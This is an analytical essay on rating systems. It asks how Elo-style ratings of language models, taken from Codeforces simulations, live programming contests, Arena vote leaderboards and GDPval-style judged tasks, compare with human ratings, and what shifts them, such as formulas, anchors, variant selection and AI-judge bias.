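*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) also found that StarCraft II fits the usual assumptions badly. By its estimates, 70 percent of sets of three players contained someone who did at least as well against the better of the other two as against the worse. This can't happen under the Bradley–Terry model, even though the three players may still have a clear order rather than form a cycle. A model that allows this predicted 76.6 percent of results correctly, compared with 71.3 percent for Bradley–Terry.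 In tennis, Bradley–Terry did slightly better, with 65.8 percent against 65.2.

Votes on language models do not always agree with the ranking fitted to them either. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) collected sets of three models from Chatbot Arena in which the first won most of its comparisons with the second, and the second won most of its comparisons with the third. A Bradley–Terry ranking kept all three in that order in 77 percent of the sets. Some of the other 23 percent may be noise, because a bare majority of votes counted as a win.

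Additivity seems to fail almost everywhere. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including online chess, Go, tennis and Chatbot Arena. In most of these tests, they computed ratings from one part of the games and checked whether adding them improved the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the rest. If the model were right, the added ratings would not help, but they did, and the researchers rejected the model for all eight sets. Even a small deviation can lead to rejection when the set of results is large, so the tests don't show that the model is badly wrong. Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the model was a poor fit for games among about 200 chess programs.

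Even so, Elo or a close relative predicted the next result best in seven of the eight cases, ahead of methods that give each player several numbers or track every pair separately. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how few games most people play. The more flexible methods have more to estimate, and there are usually too few results to do it well. When the researchers simulated players with many games each, the flexible methods predicted better than Elo.

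This supports using Elo ratings within one pool, but not for comparing people with machines. The tests measured predictions only for pairings that occur, so they can't show whether Elo would predict results between players from two groups that almost never play each other.

Bertrand and colleagues describe games that are transitive but not additive by giving each player a second number, called consistency. A player's lead over an opponent is the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies, so a very consistent player wins more reliably against weaker opponents and loses more reliably to stronger ones.

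A difference in consistency between people and engines could produce the shrinking gaps that Tomic and Kaufman described. Suppose that people have a consistency of 1 and engines of 5/3, and that two engines differ in strength by 100 points. In games against each other, the stronger engine leads by 100 × 5/3 × 5/3, or about 278 points. If both play the same person, their results differ by 100 × 5/3, or about 167 points. That is 60 percent of the first gap, in the middle of Tomic's range. But Bertrand and colleagues fitted their model to people and to programs separately, so it is not known whether engines are more consistent than people in this sense.

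## Placing language models on the Codeforces scale

A language model can attempt the problems from a past Codeforces programming contest and be ranked among the people who competed in it. Because its opponents are all human, its rating doesn't need to be converted from a machine-only scale. Developers often quote Codeforces ratings for their models, and some forecasts use them. But the rating depends a good deal on which contests the tester picks, how the model submits its answers, and which formula converts its rank into a rating.

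### From a place to a rating

Codeforces uses the Elo formula for the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, describes the rest of the method. For each contestant, the site adds up the chances that each of the others will finish ahead, then adds one because places start at 1:

expected place = 1 + sum of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

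Here r is the contestant's rating and ri is each opponent's rating. Before one contest, the user tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Another user, Petr, had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7.

After the contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of each contestant's expected and actual place. It finds the rating R at which that mean would have been the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway to R. Small corrections then keep the total number of points from growing.

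A model has no earlier rating to move, so benchmarks give it a performance rating, at which its expected place equals its actual one. CodeElo, a benchmark from January 2025, does this and has Codeforces itself judge the model's programs. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, use CodeElo's formula, which leaves out the one:

place = sum of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

Suppose a model comes first among 1,000 people who are all rated 1500. Each term of the sum must then be 1/1000, so 10^((r − 1500)/400) is 999, and r is 1500 + 400 × log10(999), or about 2700. In Codeforces' version the sum would have to be zero, but it is above zero for every finite rating. Similarly, no finite rating fits a perfect score in chess. Codeforces avoids this problem by using the geometric mean of the actual and expected places, which is above 1 even for a first place because the expected place is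 above 1.

The choice of formula matters only near the top, as these performance ratings against 1,000 opponents at 1500 show:

| Place | Formula without the one | Formula with the one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2700 | no finite rating |
| 2 | 2579 | 2700 |
| 10 | 2298 | 2317 |
| 100 | 1882 | 1884 |

Leaving out the one works like a prior, because it treats the winner as if one opponent had finished ahead. (The one was also missing from the first English version of MikeMirzayanov's post, and he added it six days later.)

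The formula also caps the rating a model can get from a contest. First place among 1,000 people rated 1000 gives about 2200, however strong the model is. With 10,000 such opponents, the cap rises to 2600. A winning model's rating therefore depends only on how many opponents it faced and how strong they were.

A person rated 1500 who won the contest against 1,000 opponents with the same rating would rise to about 1832 on Codeforces before the corrections, not to 2700. Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the winner's expected place, 501, and actual place, 1, which is about 22. That place corresponds to a rating of 2164, and the winner moves halfway there from 1500. People need several excellent contests to reach a high rating, while a simulated contestant can get one from a single result. Averaging over many contests makes the comparison fairer.

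In a contest with 1,000 opponents, all 1,000 comparisons use the same performance by the model. If the model misses a problem that it usually solves, it loses to hundreds of people at once, so having more opponents does little to reduce the luck in the result. For a contestant in the middle of the field, the rating's standard error is therefore larger than the roughly 11 points that 1,000 separate games would give.

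### One model, many ratings

Zheng and colleagues measured how much a model's rating changes when the tester varies something other than the model. They started with 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 for which they could check solutions reliably. Codeforces keeps its full tests secret, so they had language models write most of the 13,691 test cases. Tests that miss errors would inflate the models' ratings. They tested DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

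Zheng and colleagues first changed only the order of submissions. Contestants who submit a wrong program before a right one get a penalty, which can lower their rank. If a model writes several programs for one problem, the tester has to decide which to submit first. The researchers compared the best order (a correct program first) with the worst (all the failures first). The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3 235b in one Division 2 contest.

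That figure is an extreme. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference between the two orders was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. The order matters more when a model makes more attempts, because more failures can come before the success. A developer who reports a rating without the number of attempts omits information that can matter, though usually by tens of points rather than hundreds.

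The choice of contest had a much larger effect. Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions, from Division 1 for the strongest contestants to Division 4 for beginners. Zheng and colleagues ran every model on two contests from each division. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. The ceiling for weak fields can't explain a score as low as 948. If one number described the model's strength, a model that performs at 2070 in Division 2 should finish near the top in Division 4.

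The averages cover only two contests per division and obscure how uneven the results were. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 in Division 1 with a standard deviation of about 1,352, so its two scores must have been roughly 1098 and 3010 (assuming the sample standard deviation was used). DeepSeek v3.1 also scored 1098 in one of these contests, so most likely both models solved nothing in that contest and tied near the bottom. MiniMax-M2's average is therefore far from both of its results. A score of 1098 would be poor for a Division 2 contestant, while 3010 would be excellent for anyone.

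The two Division 4 contests did not separate Kimi K2 from MiniMax-M2. Both models averaged exactly 1500.5, although Kimi K2 was 334.5 points ahead in Division 1. The paper doesn't explain the tie. The formula gives two models the same rating whenever they finish in the same place, so they probably solved the same number of problems with the same penalties. The tie doesn't appear to come from a rating ceiling, because a rating of 1500 among 1,000 people rated 1000 means only about 53rd place.

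The third experiment ran the same eight contests three times, since a language model can give a different answer each time. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's averages stayed between 1919 and 1948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points and would change its eight-contest average by about 169.

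DeepSeek's own published ratings show a similar gap. According to Zheng and colleagues, the company first reported a rating of 2,029 for DeepSeek-R1 and later reported 1,530 for the same version. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2,029 would finish ahead of one rated 1,530 about 95 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues don't identify the cause of the change, but a different choice of contests could easily produce it.

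Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct comparisons of such ratings are unreliable unless testers standardize and report the settings. This seems right for comparing models whose ratings differ by a few hundred points. The problem matters less for broad claims, since Kimi K2 stayed above 1900 in all three runs on the same contests.

### Fast answers to easier problems

A model's rating also depends on when it submits its programs, which the three experiments did not vary. In many Codeforces contests, a problem is worth fewer points the later it is solved. A person working near the limit of their ability may need hours for the hardest problem they solve, and gets little more than half its points. A model that can solve a problem at all may do so in about a minute and get nearly all the points.

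In December 2024 OpenAI reported a rating of 2727 for its model o3. Codeforces user raoxj (2024) asked in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* which problems a model would have to solve to earn that rating. Codeforces rates problems as well as people, but the model would not necessarily have to solve problems rated around 2700.

For each of eight recent contests, raoxj noted the score of the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727. Then raoxj imagined a model that takes the problems in order of difficulty and solves each one on the first attempt within the first minute, until it reaches one it can't solve. In one Division 1 contest, the 2727 contestant scored 2,492 points. The imaginary model would match that score on average if it always solved the first two problems and had an 83 percent chance of solving the third. The second problem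 was rated 1600 and the third 2100.

The other contests gave similar results. In the three contests for Division 1 alone, the model needed a 69 to 83 percent chance of solving a problem rated between 2100 and 2400. The contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2 required slightly harder problems, but none with a known rating above 2500. When raoxj assumed one wrong submission per problem, the required probabilities rose by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and the required problems stayed the same.

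The 2727 is still valid as a performance rating, since speed counts for people too and the rating describes where a model finishes among human contestants. But it doesn't show that the model can solve the problems a 2727-rated person can solve. Among people, speed and the ability to solve hard problems go together closely enough for one number to cover both. In raoxj's example, the ratings for the two differ by 300 to 600 points.

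The analysis uses a hypothetical model because OpenAI had published little about how it tested the real one. The only description raoxj could find was a sentence in an earlier OpenAI post. In it, OpenAI said that its simulated contests closely matched the rules and allowed ten submissions, but did not name the contests or explain how it counted the model's working time. The same solved problems would give a different rating under different assumptions about time.

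A tester can leave out solving time by reporting only the share of problems a model solves. Many developers do this with LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of olympiad-level programming problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models trained at Nvidia on this collection. Nvidia's small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, solved 71.6 percent of the problems with one attempt each, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 69.5 percent.

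These percentages don't depend on the speed or strength of any opponents, but they don't show where people would rank. They also depend on the problems. On the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led by 65.8 percent to 51.0.

### The people in the standings

A simulated contestant's rating also depends on the other contestants' ratings, and Codeforces gives each new user two ratings. In a later post, MikeMirzayanov explains that a new account shows a rating of 0, although the site uses 1400 in its calculations. After each of the first six contests, the site adds a bonus to the displayed rating, starting with 500 points, until the two ratings match. This was meant to spare beginners from seeing their ratings fall and to discourage people from opening new accounts.

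The publicly downloadable ratings are the displayed ones. Suppose 1,000 people with an internal rating of 1400 enter a contest, and half of them are new and show 0. A model that comes 250th should get a rating of 1591. Calculated from the displayed ratings, its rating is about 1400, because almost anybody would be expected to beat the 500 opponents shown at 0. A model that comes first gets 2479 instead of 2600, which is a smaller error. The error is probably largest in Division 4, because contests for beginners attract many new accounts.

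The same list of people that can make a model's rating too low can also make its percentile too high. A newcomer who performs exactly at 1400 in a first contest has a displayed rating of 500 afterwards. If a tester compares a model's rating of 1300 with everyone's displayed ratings, the model appears to be ahead of this person.

People who secretly use AI during contests would distort the comparison further. Codeforces keeps the total of all rating changes in a contest close to zero, so the points that cheaters gain come from everyone else. If honest contestants each lost 100 points, a model that finished in the same place among them would also be rated 100 points lower.

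Cheaters with fresh accounts would do more damage, because they finish high but enter the formula with low ratings. If ninety such accounts pushed a model from 10th place to 100th among 1,000 opponents rated 1500, its rating would fall by more than 400 points. Both effects would make recent models look weaker than earlier ones with the same results. A tester could avoid this by using old contests, but their problems and solutions have been public for longer and may be in a model's training data.

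### Models and people on the same new problems

Since 2025, AI developers have increasingly entered their systems in major contests alongside human contestants. The problems are new, so the systems can't have seen them, and everyone has the same amount of time. Comparing the scores is enough to show who did better, without a rating formula.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, teams of three shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems, with no credit for partial solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 and would have won. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest problem, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission. Google's system started 10 minutes after the teams and solved 10. The software developer Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's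 system could run its code during the contest but had no internet access.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gives partial credit. Each of its six problems is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when only five of 330 people scored higher.

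In August 2026 Nvidia's researchers ran a system on the IOI problems during the contest, before the organizers published them. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the threshold for gold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe it was the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial, and the organizers didn't supervise it.

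Much of the system's strength came from how it used its 50 submissions. For each problem, the model wrote 200 candidate programs, and the system submitted ten that differed from each other. The scores showed which subtasks each program had solved, and the model used them to write 200 more programs, for five rounds in total. In the last round of the live contest, it wrote 1,000 candidates and tested them on its own inputs before choosing ten.

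On the 2025 problems, Nvidia's larger model scored 304 with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. The gold threshold that year was 438.3, so whether the model reached gold depended on the number of attempts. For the 2026 contest, the researchers compressed the model even though this made its individual answers worse, because it could then write almost four times as many in the available time.

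People may also submit 50 programs, so the attempts were fair under the rules, but the hardware was less equal, since Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once. Ficek and colleagues reasonably describe the result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, not with equal resources. The score therefore reflects the model, the procedure and the hardware together, and a user who asks the same model for one program gets much weaker performance.

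*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares a model with IOI contestants without such a procedure. GPT-5.5, on a medium reasoning setting, wrote one program at a time and got no feedback. On the problem Prisoner Challenge, it averaged 28.6 points more than the contestants and came within about 10 points of the gold medalists. On two others, Message and Migrations, it scored less than the average contestant and less than half as much as the gold medalists. The contestants' average score hardly changed between problems.

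The model had far fewer chances than the contestants, who had five hours for three problems and could combine their best results on each subtask, so the comparison underrates what GPT-5.5 could do in a real contest. But the uneven scores are still informative, because a handicap that was the same for every problem should have lowered them all similarly. A model's rank among people can depend on which three problems the organizers choose.

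### The AtCoder finals of 2026

The clearest results against the best human competitors come from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Its World Tour Finals have a heuristic division, with one open-ended optimization problem, and an algorithm division, with several problems that have exact solutions. In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model led for much of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Between that final and the next, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people.

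In July 2026 OpenAI's agent entered both finals as an exhibition and won both. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The agent solved them all, scoring 8,300 points. The highest-scoring human, tour1st, scored 4,300, which is consistent with solving the two easiest problems and one of the hardest. None of the 12 finalists solved either of the other two.

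The agent solved three problems quickly, as it usually had in tests on earlier contests. According to The Decoder, the fourth took about three hours and several failed attempts, and the last took even longer. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problems the team had seen. The speed advantage in raoxj's analysis therefore can't explain this win. Minaiev also said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, ran inside a small program that let it use more computing power, and had no internet access.

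On new problems, with the same time limit, AI systems have scored higher than all the leading people present, and the AtCoder agent solved problems that none of them solved. Simulated ratings could not establish this, whereas these results hold even if a rating scale's zero point or spread is wrong. The earlier argument over whether a 2727 rating meant solving 2700-rated problems now matters much less for the strongest systems.

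A single contest is still weak evidence about the size of the lead. After the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues ran their general procedure five more times on the same problems, without the changes they had made for the live contest. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The lowest was about three points below the best human score, and the average was 23 points above it. The system was therefore probably better than that contestant on these problems, but a live run of the general procedure could have come second.

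People's results vary as well. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) lists ratings for all 12 finalists. The highest was tourist's, at 3797. Four finalists were rated higher than tour1st, who had 3381 but finished ahead of them all. With a different set of five problems, someone else might have had the best human score, and it might have been closer to the agent's.

If AtCoder's ratings are treated as Elo ratings, the formula without the added 1 would give the agent about 3920 for finishing first among these 12 people, roughly 120 points above tourist. The formula with the added 1 gives no finite rating for first place. The agent would have received the same 3920 with 4,301 points instead of 8,300, because the formula uses only its place. This rating would not be equivalent to 3920 on Codeforces, which has a separate pool of players.

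AtCoder also let other users attempt the algorithm problems in an unrated contest of the same length (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, 2026). More participants would help to show how difficult the problems were for people at different ratings. But because the agent had already solved every problem, measuring how far ahead it was would require harder problems or less time.

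The heuristic final has no maximum score for an agent to reach. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) gives contestants one problem and two days, with a final test on inputs they have not seen. Psyho suggested measuring the agent's lead in working time. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Psyho's guess that the people would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent's score, though Psyho stressed that this was hard to predict.

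## Chat leaderboards with no human contestants

A model that attempts a Codeforces contest gets its rating from how it ranks among the human contestants. On an arena leaderboard, all the contestants are models, and people only vote. The best-known of these leaderboards started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

Arena doesn't name the two models until the user has voted for one of the answers or called a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count, and the site draws new models after every vote. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

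Anyone can take part, and voters write their own prompts, so the ratings reflect what these voters prefer on the prompts they choose to write. Few prompts need an expert. Only 5.5 percent qualified as expert-level when Arena introduced a separate ranking for them in November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). People also ask about things they don't know, and may then vote for the answer that sounds right.

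In September 2026 Arena had Claude Fable 5 at 1506 on its text list and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493. With a lead of 13 points, Fable 5's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−13/400)) = 0.519

So voters should prefer Fable 5 in about 52 of 100 comparisons, counting ties as half. Arena lists a model once it has 1,000 votes. With that many votes, the earlier standard error formula gives a margin of about 22 points either way, so a 13-point lead could easily be luck. It would take about 2,700 direct comparisons between two models this close to establish which is ahead.

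Gaps are also small between models of very different quality. A version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, had 1280 on the same list. Fable 5 was 226 points higher, which means it should score only 79 percent against it. Many requests are so easy that both models answer them well, and some votes are close to random. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's research paper, acknowledges that human preferences are noisy. Suppose one model's answer is better 99 percent of the time, but one vote in five is a coin flip. The better model then wins 89 percent of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 798 points to 367. Careless voting therefore narrows the gaps on the list, even if it favors no model.

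### Why the numbers look like chess ratings

A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives each player a small number, usually between about −2 and 2. Arena multiplies these numbers by 400 and adds 1000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". Without it, Fable 5 would be rated 1.265 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.2325. The rescaling doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can tempt readers to compare an AI's rating with a club chess player's.

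A rating of 1000 was roughly the middle of the pool in both of the following lists, and does not stand for a human level or even a fixed level of AI. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, led the first list, in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), with 1169. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the site's ranking code, includes a sample run on votes from 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a far better model than Vicuna-13B but has a lower rating because its competitors were better too.

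Today's text list evidently has a different zero point, since even the small Gemma model is rated 1280. An early version of the code fixed the model LLaMA-13B at 800. Neither the FAQ nor the current leaderboard policy names an anchor for the text list. The anchor must be a model or a constant, because no human has ever played.

Arena also publishes ratings of this kind that don't come from votes. Its *Coding Index* (2026) rates agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, from signals in users' sessions, such as whether the agent completed the task and whether the user praised it or complained. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1487 and Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1380. The index doesn't use direct comparisons, so this 107-point lead doesn't correspond to a 65 percent score in them, as it would on a leaderboard based on votes.

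### What moves a rating when the model stays the same

New entrants can lower every existing model's rating if the scale sets the pool's average at 1000. Suppose 100 models average 1000 and ten new ones arrive, each rated 1200. The average rises by 18 points, so resetting it to 1000 takes 18 points from each old model, although the gaps between them stay the same. An anchor prevents this shift, but new models can still change the gaps where leads don't add up, as happens with near-copies.

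The choice of requests also affects the ratings. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and in May it began counting the votes from them. The added requests are longer, harder, and more often about coding, which helps models that are good at such work.

These votes also had two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the fit, and it uses the same method for writing style:

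log10(odds that A beats B) = (Ra − Rb)/400 + b × (difference in length, formatting or position)

The fit estimates b together with the ratings. If a certain difference in length is worth 35 points, the longer of two equally good answers wins 55 percent of the votes. The extra term attributes those 35 points to length, so the two models get the same rating. When Arena first tried this on its votes in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjustment can underrate a model, since a longer answer is sometimes better because of what it adds.

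Other changes come from how Arena handles its data. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to comparisons that appear often, so that a popular model does not dominate the fit. It also removed about 10 percent of votes because they repeated very common prompts, and later excluded voters with abnormal voting patterns. In July 2026 it recalculated Fable 5's ratings on four lists using only votes from that month on. That autumn it redefined two of the signals used in its agent rankings within two weeks, and many models moved in the rankings.

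### Testing in private and publishing the best

A developer can also raise its place on the leaderboard by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena let a small group of companies test several unreleased models privately and publish the score of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own variants on Arena and gained points even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

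The share of such a gain that comes from luck depends on how much the variants differ. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For ten identical models with 1,000 votes each, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, so the highest score would be about 17 points too high. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65, far more than voting noise would produce with that many votes. Most of that gain would therefore come from real differences between the variants and would persist with new voters. However, the chosen variant would have been selected for pleasing Arena's voters, which does not necessarily make it a better model.

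The dispute followed an embarrassment over Meta's Llama 4. Willison recounts that the version that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. LMArena has defended its rules by saying that it treats all models the same and ranks only public ones. Its FAQ adds that companies test many variants privately anyway, and that Arena opens this process to everyone.

Arena has since tightened its rules but has not banned the practice. In September 2025, it began labeling scores based on votes from before a model's release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers who wanted an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one they would release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these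 rules and still allows developers to test multiple variants before a release.

Fresh votes are a good way to remove the 17 points gained by luck, because the winner is scored again on votes that weren't used to select it. They don't correct for selecting models that suit the voters' taste.

### What a human entry would need

Arena's policy currently admits only AI models. If that changed, someone would have to choose which person to enter. Arena sorts its prompts into occupational fields that include software, law, medicine and mathematics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. A team of specialists could share one entry, but the rating would describe the team and how it divided the work.

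The time limit would affect the rating just as much. A lawyer writes a worse answer in two minutes than in a day. An answer that took much longer than the model's would also reveal which contestant is human, unless the site delayed the model's answer. At 20 minutes per answer, the minimum of 1,000 votes would take more than 300 hours of work.

If a lawyer competed on Arena, voters who couldn't check the legal answers would reward the lawyer for sounding convincing. Arena's style corrections might not suit human answers either, because Arena estimated them from comparisons between models.

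OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) settles these questions by using set tasks instead of open chat. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based them on the kind of work they do, which typically produces documents, spreadsheets and slides. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

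According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, did at least as well as the professional on 47 to 48 percent of the tasks, and GPT-4o did so on about 12 percent. These figures count ties as successes, so they overstate the models' Elo scores. Opus 4.1 would be about 17 Elo points behind the professionals if none of its successes were ties, and about 53 points behind if ties made up 10 percent of all comparisons.

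Adding new models can't change such a result, because each comparison is between one model and a person. But the human work consists of single pieces by different people, so it shows a typical professional level and little about how much professionals differ. The tasks also come with full instructions, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants.

### The same tasks without the professionals

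The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public and publishes a rating list called GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compares two models' files for the same task and picks the better submission or declares a tie. The company then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results to produce the ratings.

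In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error were about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600 as the reference point, so the judges would be expected to prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's 82 percent of the time.

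An earlier version did include people. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the scale so that the professionals' own work stood at about 1000, systems-analysis.ru reports. An older scale remained in use beside it, and a third list from the same company, AA-Briefcase, has its own anchor:

| List | What its anchor or reference point is |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, original scale | GPT-5 (medium) stands at 1000 |
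| GDPval-AA v2, June 2026 | Professionals' work, about 1000 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1600 |
| AA-Briefcase | GPT-5.5 (medium), 1000 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 1638 on the June scale and 1890 on the original one. Comparing the original rating with the June scale's human expert level of 1000 would overstate the model's lead over professionals by 252 points.

Even on the scale with the human reference point, the lead is hard to take at face value. Claude Fable 5 entered at 1818, or 818 points above the professionals. That gap implies that the judges would prefer the professional's work in about one comparison in 112, or on about two of the 220 tasks. Nine months earlier, human experts had preferred the professionals' work to the best model's more than half the time. Models improved a great deal in between, but part of the gap may come from how the leaderboard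 measures it. Once Artificial Analysis has rough estimates, it mostly pairs models with similar ratings. If it treated the professionals' work the same way, the gap between them and the top model was calculated largely from a chain of comparisons between models.

By July, Fable 5's rating had fallen 62 points to about 1756, again with the professionals at 1000. The pool and its comparisons had changed, but there was no known change in the model.

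### When the judges are models too

Lists like this one depend on AI judges being fair to human work. These judges could prefer AI output even when the human work is better.

Artificial Analysis uses three judges partly to limit favoritism toward a judge's own model family. It checked for such favoritism on a legal benchmark with a different panel and found little. The GDPval-AA standings are also reassuring, since two of the top three models come from companies without a judge on the panel.

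Adding more AI judges doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for AI work in general. Suppose experts consider a model and a professional equally good, but AI judges pick the model 70 percent of the time. The model then appears 147 points ahead. If the judges favor every model equally, every model's lead over people is 147 points too large, but the ranking of models can still be correct, as with a wrong anchor.

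Measuring how often AI judges agree with experts is not enough to rule this out. According to systems-analysis.ru, OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71 percent of the time. The grader's disagreements with the experts could be spread evenly, which would leave the model's score against people intact, or they could nearly all favor the model, which would inflate it. A tester would have to report which side the disagreements favor on pairs that include human work.

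Artificial Analysis has a correction for unreliable judges on AA-Briefcase, but it addresses noise. If q is a judge's reliability and E the expected score from the ratings, the usual form of this model gives the chance that the judge picks A as

q × E + (1 − q) × (1 − E)

With q = 0.9, an observed score of 89 percent corresponds to an E of about 99 percent, so the formula undoes the shrinkage that coin-flip votes caused in the earlier example. When the company adopted the method, the ratings changed but their order stayed largely the same. The formula doesn't correct for a judge who consistently prefers AI work, because it treats mistakes in both directions alike.

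### Freelance projects with a human result for each

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human work in every comparison. It gives AI agents projects that freelancers completed for pay, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent achieved this on 2.5 percent of the projects.

If there were no ties, the Elo formula would put that agent about 636 points behind the freelancers, and ties would widen the gap. A month earlier, the best model on GDPval had matched or beaten the professional on nearly half of the tasks. Both results can be correct because the two tests use different tasks, but a reader who knew only the GDPval result would have expected a much smaller gap.

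The order of the models could also change with the tasks. GDPval-AA rates Claude Opus 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 by 36 points, but Fable 5.2 might still be closer to human professionals on freelance projects. A leaderboard with only models can't show whether it is.

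## Ways to connect machine and human ratings

People who design exams face a similar problem. When two groups of students take two different exams, a lower average on one may mean weaker students or harder questions, and the scores alone can't show which. Putting both exams on one scale, which test designers call equating, requires something the two groups or the two exams share.

One solution is to have some students, called "common persons", take both exams. Their ability is the same both times, so any difference in their scores comes from the exams. The other is to put some of the same questions, called "common items", in both exams. Differences in scores on these questions come from the students.

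Both ideas carry over to ratings because a standard model for exams, the Rasch model, has the same form as the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. On the Elo scale it reads

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

A bot that plays against both people and engines can link their ratings as a common person. Chess puzzles that both people and engines try to solve can link them as common items.

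Equating can correct for spread as well as offset. Suppose three bots have ratings on both an engine list and a human list:

| Bot | Engine list | Human list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1800 | 1900 |
| 2 | 2300 | 2230 |
| 3 | 2800 | 2470 |

The averages are 2300 and 2200, and the standard deviations are 500 and 286. A common method matches both, so that

H = 2200 + (286/500) × (M − 2300)

One engine point is then worth 0.57 human points. The formula gives the three bots ratings of 1914, 2200 and 2486, all within 30 points of their human ratings. Larger errors would mean that the bots don't do equally well against engines and humans, which no linear formula could correct. With a single bot, one could calculate the offset between the two scales but couldn't compare their spread or check the formula's errors.

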